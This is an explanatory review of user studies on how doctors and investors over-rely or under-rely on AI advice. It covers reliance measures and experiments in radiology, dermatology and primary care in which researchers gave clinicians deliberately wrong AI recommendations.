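# Over-reliance and Under-reliance on AI Advice in Medicine and Finance: What User Studies Show

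## How reliance on AI advice is defined and measured

Reliance on AI advice means acting on what an AI system recommends while keeping the final decision. Doctors get such advice on scans, skin lesions and diagnoses, bank staff on loan applications, and investors on what to buy and sell. The advice is sometimes wrong, so recipients must judge in each case whether to take it. Researchers study how well people make this judgment, mostly through experiments that use cases with known correct answers.

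Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, an AI system classifies it as cancer, and a biopsy later confirms cancer. If she changed her mind after seeing the AI's classification, she relied on it appropriately. If she kept her original diagnosis, she under-relied on it. Now suppose an investor expects a company's profits to rise, an AI forecasting tool predicts a fall, and profits rise. If he dropped his own forecast and sold his shares, he over-relied on the tool. If he ignored the tool and kept his shares, that also counts as appropriate reliance.

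Appropriate reliance is following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Many researchers define these two errors more strictly. They count over-reliance only when a person gives up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and under-reliance only when a person keeps a wrong judgment despite right advice. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the AI system also missed, but would have missed it anyway, over-relies only in the looser sense. Researchers call a professional's decision to depart from the system's recommendation an override.

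These definitions all go by the outcome, and some researchers object that following wrong advice can be reasonable when the adviser is usually right.

### Misuse and disuse

Before today's AI systems existed, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on how people use automation called over-reliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". They traced disuse mainly to false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the dangerous event is when they set an alarm's sensitivity, so most of the warnings are false and operators stop heeding them.

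Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adopted the terms "misuse" and "disuse". They illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrated disuse with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Research on AI advice has largely replaced these terms with "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", though the older words still appear.

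Over-reliance and under-reliance are easy to confuse with two of their possible causes, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system over one's own information or contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. A doctor may accept an AI's wrong diagnosis out of automation bias, but she may also accept it because she was tired, or because the case was hard and she had no better idea.

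### Why trust is a poor guide to reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for instance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe people's decisions. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argued that questionnaires are suitable only for measuring trust, and records of decisions only for measuring reliance, because how people feel about a system can differ from what they do.

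Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that is shaped by beliefs about a system and feeds into an intention to use it. That intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on advice they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who, after a bad experience, distrusts a program that predicts reoffending but still bases sentences on its scores, because there is no alternative or because it takes some of the responsibility off the judge.

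The measured correlation between trust and reliance is weak to moderate. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that compared people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that the correlation was quite low on average. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between answers on a trust scale and agreement with the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but turned to them less. They relied heavily on AI although they complained of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics.

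Clinicians' trust ratings can show that they distinguish good AI advice from bad without showing how often they follow the bad advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 short fictional patient cases. Every case came with a written diagnosis and recommendation from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ten recommendations were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other eleven wrong. Participants rated the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point trust scale, so they noticed the errors to some degree. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the right ones (112 of 680), even though the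 researchers told them after every case whether the AI had been right. These figures are slightly uncertain because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

Even if trust perfectly predicted how often people follow AI advice, it would not predict how often they are right to follow it. If 80% of an AI's recommendations are correct, someone who accepts them all follows the AI only 20 percentage points more often than someone who accepts just the correct ones, but also accepts every wrong recommendation. In medicine, attitudes nonetheless get more attention than behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 28 of 57 studies reported gains in self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, while 11 reported favourable changes in what clinicians did.

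### Judgment-first and advice-first designs

Researchers observe reliance using one of two basic designs. In a judgment-first design, people record their own answer, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. This procedure comes from older research on advice between humans. Psychologists call the person who decides the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". In an advice-first design, people see the case and the AI's advice together and answer once. Choudhury and colleagues used this design.

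The judgment-first design is useful because it records changes of mind. If a doctor correctly writes "cancer", sees the AI's "no cancer" and then writes "no cancer", she very probably abandoned the correct diagnosis because of the advice. An advice-first study records only her final "no cancer", so the researcher can't tell whether she deferred to the AI or thought so all along. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference, because advice that leads a competent person to abandon the right answer does a different kind of harm from advice that fails to help someone who could not have solved the case alone.

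Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice makes a study less realistic. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the AI's output appears. They also warn that people may anchor on an answer they have committed to, in which case the experiment would overstate how stubborn they are when they work normally. Writing down an answer also seems likely to make people look harder at the case, which could make them better at catching the AI's errors. A low rate of over-reliance in a judgment-first study may therefore be partly due to the procedure.

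Advice-first designs avoid these distortions and can recover part of the lost information with an unaided baseline, which measures how well the same or similar people do on the same cases without AI. Suppose doctors working alone get 70% of a set of cases right, and a comparable group who see wrong advice on those cases get 50%. The wrong advice then lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. This group comparison does not show which doctors gave up a correct judgment, and if the advice also prompted some doctors to think again and correct themselves, the two effects partly cancel.

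### Four outcomes when person and AI disagree

Schemmer and colleagues built the most widely used strict measure on the judgment-first design. It excludes every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If a loan officer thinks an applicant will repay and the AI agrees, we can't tell from her final "yes" whether she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 lay people used an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, left out such cases for the same reason. In a yes-or-no decision, this exclusion leaves four possible outcomes.

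| First judgment | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI | Over-reliance |

Two rates follow from the counts:

Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

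Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of AI would score 1 on each. Subtracting them from 1 gives the strict rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, respectively. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will score perfectly, because some AI errors follow no pattern that people could learn. When all errors are like this, they note, the best policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average.

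Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured the two rates in 223 dermatologists, who classified 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched in 139 of them, a relative AI reliance of 10%. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of them, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. The other 82 switched to a wrong answer, so the net gain was 57 correct answers in about 5,350 classifications, which matches the improvement of one percentage point that Küper and colleagues reported. The net gain depends on the number of opportunities as well as the rates. The dermatologists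 had more than twice as many chances to gain from the AI as to lose by it, but used few of them.

### One hundred cases worked through

In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads 100 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer. On her own she is right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Both are right in 58 cases, only she is right in 12, only the AI is right in 22, and both are wrong in 8, so they disagree in 34 cases. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

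In the 22 cases where only the AI is right, she switches to its answer in 11 and keeps her own in the other 11, so her strict under-reliance is 11 out of 22, or 50%. In the 12 cases where only she is right, she switches in 3, so her strict over-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%. She starts with 70 correct answers, gains 11, loses 3, and ends with 78.

The AI helped her get 78 cases right instead of 70. But she would have had 80 right if she had followed it every time, and 92, the most possible by switching, if she had switched in all of the 22 cases and none of the 12. Schemmer and colleagues count a person's reliance as appropriate overall only if the final accuracy beats both the person alone and the AI alone, so the doctor narrowly misses their standard, with 78 right against the AI's 80.

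However, she switched selectively, following the AI in half of the disagreements where it was right and in a quarter of those where it was wrong. If she had picked her 14 switches at random from the 34 disagreements, her expected score would have been about 74 correct answers. The difference between that and her actual score reflects her discrimination, the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates discrimination from her general readiness to follow the AI.

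### Weight of advice

Many financial judgments are numbers. An investor who estimates what a share will be worth in a year cannot simply accept or reject an AI forecast, because he can also move part of the way towards it. For such estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which also comes from research on human advisers:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

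If an investor first estimates 100, the AI forecasts 140, and the investor's final estimate is 112, he has moved 12 of the 40 points toward the forecast, so the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it in full. The formula requires participants to give an estimate before they see the advice, and it is undefined when that estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is zero.

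The weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, not whether they should. If the share ends the year at 140, the investor moved too little, and if it ends at 100, he should have kept his original estimate. His weight is 0.3 either way. A mean weight of 0.3 also doesn't show how individuals behaved. It can come from a group in which everyone moves a little toward the forecast, or from one in which three people in ten adopt it outright and the rest ignore it.

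### No agreed measure

Researchers have not settled on any of these methods. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases for studies published since 2018 that tested people's reliance on AI, and kept 22 of the 729 results. They excluded, among others, studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer, without separating responses to right and wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used a judgment-first procedure and four used an advice-first one, with some using both. Thirteen reported a measure of over-reliance. Only eight reported a measure called under-reliance, but ten reported relative AI reliance, which captures much the same thing.

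Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three groups. Ten studies measure reliance by the final answer alone, ten use the strict approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a scheme based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The same behavior can therefore have different labels. Giving up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one is called correct AI reliance under the strict approach, but "beneficial over-reliance" under the scheme based on influence.

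The numbers clash as well, as the doctor with her 100 scans can show. Every row below describes the same decisions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, strict | 3 of the 12 cases where only she was right | 25% |
| Under-reliance, strict | 11 of the 22 cases where only the AI was right | 50% |
| Over-reliance, by final answers | 11 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong | 55% |
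| Under-reliance, by final answers | 11 of the 80 cases where the AI was right | 14% |
| Agreement fraction | 80 of 100 final answers match the AI's | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 14 of 34 disagreements | 41% |

The doctor's main fault is ignoring good advice when measured by the strict rates, but accepting bad advice when measured by her final answers. The difference comes from the cases in which she and the AI agreed. The final-answer method counts the 8 scans that both got wrong as over-reliance and the 58 that both got right as good reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues offer another measure, which compares how often a person follows the AI with how often the AI is right. The doctor follows it in 80 cases out of 100 and it is right in 80, so by that measure she relies on it neither too much nor too little. They add that such a match guarantees very little, because with an AI that is right in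 7 cases out of 10, a person who follows it in exactly 7 can get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the cases right, depending on which 7.

The review's own definitions also differ from common practice. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide the number of each type of error by the total number of disagreements, which would put the doctor's over-reliance at 9% and her under-reliance at 32%. They also print the weight-of-advice formula with its numerator and denominator swapped. Two studies that report "over-reliance of 25%" may therefore have measured different things, and comparing them is safe only after checking the numerator and denominator each used.

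Nearly all of these measures also assume that advice is either right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI, such as LLMs, often has no single correct answer to compare it with. A chatbot's answer about chest pain may name the right condition but be wrong about how urgently the patient needs care, and the patient may accept only one of these parts.

The choice of participants limits the findings further. In 20 of the 22 studies they were novices, mostly crowd workers who do short paid tasks online. Seven of the studies used simulated AI advice. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying birds and finding a way through a maze. Some studies used medical or financial tasks, but crowd workers did most of those too, including loan approval and drug prescription.

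## The case that doctors rely on AI too much

Hospitals and regulators count on doctors to catch the errors that diagnostic AI makes. The European Union's AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk and will require human oversight of most AI-enabled medical devices from August 2028. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a doctor can meet such a requirement by signing off on a recommendation without examining it.

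Researchers who believe that doctors rely on AI too much doubt that this safeguard works. They argue that wrong advice makes clinicians perform worse than they would alone, even when they have had training in AI and are free to ignore the advice. Similarly, five radiology societies write in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies call into question the common expectation that the human reader and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. Researchers who hold this view can accept that AI advice helps on average. They are concerned about the cases in which the AI is wrong and the doctor, working alone, would have been right.

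A study can fully test whether doctors rely on AI too much only if it also measures how they perform without AI. If a doctor does worse with wrong advice than with right advice, she may have abandoned a correct judgment of her own, or she may just have lacked the help that right advice would have given her. Several of the best-known studies compare only right advice with wrong advice.

### A trial among physicians trained in AI

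Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had the training and freedom to ignore AI advice. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, as well as conventional reference sources.

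The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

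These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three cases would be about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, so the loss among those who did would be larger.

However, the trial did not measure how physicians did without AI advice, so part of the gap may reflect help to the first group rather than harm to the second. Sánchez notes that every participant had taken the course, so there is no way to tell how untrained physicians would have done. The twenty hours of training did not remove the effect, but may have reduced it. Zwaan and colleagues have also criticised the trial, in a dispute over whether following wrong advice is always a mistake.

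Doctors now have access to much stronger models than GPT-4o, but this matters less here than in most studies of AI advice because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial measures how a plausible error affects doctors, not how often a current model would make one.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The mammography study that the radiology societies cite is *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested category with each image and believed it came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

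| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound staff, makes clear that the figures of roughly 80% in the first column are for radiologists given correct advice, not for radiologists working alone. The experiment therefore had no unaided baseline. The 60-point difference among inexperienced radiologists combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the data are not enough to separate the two. For instance, if these radiologists would have scored 65% alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 45 points, but if they would have scored 40%, the drop was only about 20.

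Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but that the experiment does not measure how large the effect is in routine screening.

It is also unclear how much doctors over-rely on AI because the adviser is a machine. Sánchez describes another experiment, in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent either way. Doctors can over-rely on AI simply because they tend to give weight to advice when they are unsure, even if they don't defer to computers in particular.

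### Comparisons with unaided work

An eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews, provides better evidence that advice can make doctors perform worse than they would alone. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The missing prompts led them to find fewer of these cancers. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the study compared the same readers with and without AI, which is the comparison needed to test the claim.

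*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study with an unaided baseline. Its 259 participants in Sweden were 33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students. They looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between a normal ear, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Immediately afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities presented as coming from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which pointed to the correct diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong one for three. The participants did not know this.

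With the fictitious AI, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but accuracy on the three images with wrong advice fell from 41% to 25%. These images were harder than the rest even without AI advice, but the fall is still informative because the same people judged the same images both times.

The counts from Hedman and colleagues also allow a strict measure of over-reliance. In 322 cases the participant was right at first and then saw wrong advice, and in 174 of these (54%) the participant switched to a wrong answer. Some of these switches probably had nothing to do with the AI, since participants also switched to the right answer on the second viewing in 44 of the 455 cases in which both they and the AI had been wrong. Even so, 54% is far above the strict rate of about 14% among the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied. But those dermatologists were specialists working in their own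 field, whereas most of the Swedish participants were trainees or students, and the three misleading images were difficult.

The losses were much smaller in Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. The study tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers in 2021, mostly from the United Kingdom and Ireland. Each participant was given three X-ray examinations of arms or hands from a pool of 21 and first decided without help whether they showed a pathology such as a fracture. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was a real system that had performed well on test images, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 clinical examinations.

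When the AI was right, participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% before any AI feedback to 62.6% after its verdict. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. Rainey and colleagues reported that only the rise was statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that the AI's errors were on examinations that people found comparatively easy, the reverse of the situation in the eardrum study. Participants' average trust in the AI dropped by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale between the start and the end, although nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

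In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. The other 120 served as a different kind of baseline, in which the assistant also listened and produced diagnoses but the doctor could not see them. One of the paper's three listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and supplied the licence for the study.

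The hidden diagnoses show how often doctors would have made the AI's mistake without its help. When doctors could see the AI's diagnoses and it was wrong about the likeliest one, they put forward the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI made the same kind of error but doctors couldn't see its diagnoses, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%). A study that only counted agreement with wrong advice would have reported an over-reliance rate of 57%, although most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). This result is compatible with substantial over-reliance and also with none.

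The same study found that doctors diagnosed better with the assistant. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The company's involvement is a reason to be more cautious about this result than about the sign of over-reliance, which reflects badly on the product. The doctors without the assistant had no reference works, internet or colleagues to consult, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant helped most on the hardest cases, but doctors did 7.7 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. That fits the idea that advice does the most harm where doctors need it least, but Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern only as a hypothesis to test.

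Jabbour and colleagues also found, in 2023, that hospital clinicians diagnosed less accurately with a deliberately biased AI than without AI. Across the studies that measured unaided performance, wrong advice led doctors to get diagnoses wrong that they would have got right alone. The loss ranged from about 5 percentage points among the X-ray readers to 32 among the breast-screening readers, so together these studies support a narrower claim than the mammography figures suggest.

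The AI advice in all of these experiments was also wrong more often than a hospital should tolerate: 14% of the time in the eardrum study, 38% in the simulated consultations and 43% in the X-ray study. Fewer errors would harm fewer patients, but they might also make doctors less watchful, so any one error could be more likely to get past them in practice than in the experiments.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

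Clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study still accepted wrong AI recommendations even though they received feedback after every case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied the problem in two experiments with 223 physicians in total, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The physicians averaged 13 years of professional experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

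Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients for a made-up disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, and the screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. In fact, both kinds of patient responded identically. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

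| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

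In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients the AI labelled less sensitive. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients labelled highly sensitive and concluded that it worked. After 60 patients, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. Neither attitudes to AI nor ratings of its reliability predicted how the physicians treated patients, although Vinas and colleagues had expected those who thought well of AI to follow the labels more closely.

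The physicians' own decisions partly explain why the evidence in the first experiment did not correct their mistake. They treated fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients, and untreated patients rarely recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others. The label would therefore look accurate when comparing the two groups as a whole, and only a comparison of the treated patients in each group would show that it was wrong. Each physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so saw very little of what happens to such patients without the drug.

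This explanation fails for the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or what the physician did. Ratings rose with the number of doses a physician had given. A physician who treats often and sees frequent recoveries can wrongly credit the drug for them. Psychologists call this error an illusion of causality.

Neither experiment included a group that treated patients without labels, so physicians might have overrated the useless drug even without AI. The difference between the two kinds of patient is firmer evidence that the labels influenced physicians, because the patients differed only in their labels. But the physicians may have been deferring to classification in general rather than to AI. In an earlier study that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public. The task was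 also artificial, because the physicians had no medical history or test results to compare with the label, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues themselves advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

### Whether only novices are misled

Many participants in these studies were students or trainees, so one could object that wrong advice misleads only inexperienced people. The clearest support for this objection comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers working alone rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's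 marking. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. However, each group's 30 readings reflect the habits of only a few people.

The contrast looks even sharper in Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. They asked 21 clinicians, 11 of them fully trained and the rest trainees, whether children described in real case records should be referred for an autism evaluation. Each clinician judged two cases with AI software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis, and two cases without it. When the software was wrong, trainees judged none of the cases correctly, while fully trained clinicians judged 67% correctly.

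But the 0% is based on four decisions and the 67% on six. If the four correct answers were scattered at random among those ten decisions, all four would go to the trained clinicians about one time in 14. One of the two cases with wrong suggestions was also flawed, because the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that he did not, and only two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who read the record without the software. The study is little more than a reason to test trainees in larger numbers.

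The following table compares the results of five studies. In each entry, the number before the arrow is accuracy under the condition in the last column, and the number after it is accuracy with wrong advice. For the brain scans, accuracy means rating a scan with a false alarm as unremarkable.

| Task | Least experienced group | Most experienced group | Condition before the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
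| Mammograms | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% | Right advice |
| Eardrum photographs | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% | No AI, same images |
| X-rays | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% | No AI, same examinations |
| Brain scans | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% | No AI, same scans |
| Autism records | 65% → 0% | 68% → 67% | No AI, all cases |

Experience seems to protect doctors only partly. In every study, the most experienced group kept a larger share of its correct answers. But very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, and doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work lost more than a third of their correct answers on the misleading eardrum images.

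Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that their most experienced physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They base this on an index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for these physicians and 1.4 for medical students, and they take values above 1 to mean that the AI misled people. The index appears to be the number of correct answers that participants gave up divided by the number they kept, since 174 divided by 148 gives the reported overall value of 1.2. If so, an index of 1 means that people gave up half of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. By this calculation, the most experienced physicians gave up about 47% and the students about 58%, which is a real but modest difference.

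The fall in percentage points can also mislead, because a group that starts with low accuracy has less to lose. In that study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 20 points among the most experienced doctors and by 18 among the students, which makes the experts look more vulnerable. But the students had been right only 35% of the time to begin with, so they lost about half of their correct answers.

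Experience could protect doctors by helping them tell right AI advice from wrong, or just by making them less willing to follow any AI advice, including good advice. The X-ray study suggests the first explanation. Students reported changing their minds after 33% of the AI's verdicts and qualified radiographers after 19%, yet the radiographers gained slightly more accuracy than the students when the AI was right (14.7 points against 13.0) and lost less than half as much when it was wrong (4.3 against 9.6). In the eardrum study, too, the most experienced doctors gained 16 points from right advice, about as much as everyone else. Only the autism study suggests that experience just makes doctors more sceptical of AI. Its trained clinicians did no better with right suggestions (56%) than with wrong ones (67%), but its numbers are too small to be conclusive.

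Experienced doctors' judgment is a valuable but unreliable check on AI. That check may also weaken over time if doctors who work with AI every day lose some of their skill at working without it, as one study of colonoscopy suggests.

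## The case that doctors rely on AI too little

Doctors have more to gain than to lose from the advice of an AI system that is right more often than they are. Some researchers therefore see under-reliance as the more harmful error. They accept that wrong advice misleads doctors, but argue that where AI is more accurate than most specialists, patients lose more because doctors give good advice too little weight.

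The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right, and they gained only 57 correct answers from its advice. If they had adopted the AI's answer every time, they would have gained 815, raising their accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

Still, a doctor who often rejects AI advice does not necessarily rely on it too little. Some of her rejections may be right because she knows things about the patient that the AI does not. To test for under-reliance, researchers have to estimate how much weight the advice deserved and compare it with the weight doctors gave it. The most detailed attempt is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

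### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to rate its likelihood and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

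The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gave a probability for each finding from the image alone. The researchers had radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

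The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it, as in a judgment-first design. In the last two versions, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI.

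The participants had reason to take the AI seriously. They learned how it had performed against radiologists in earlier research, studied its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

To decide which answers were right, the researchers asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the five radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%.

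### Why the average did not improve

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88, which was better than 86% of participants. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked.

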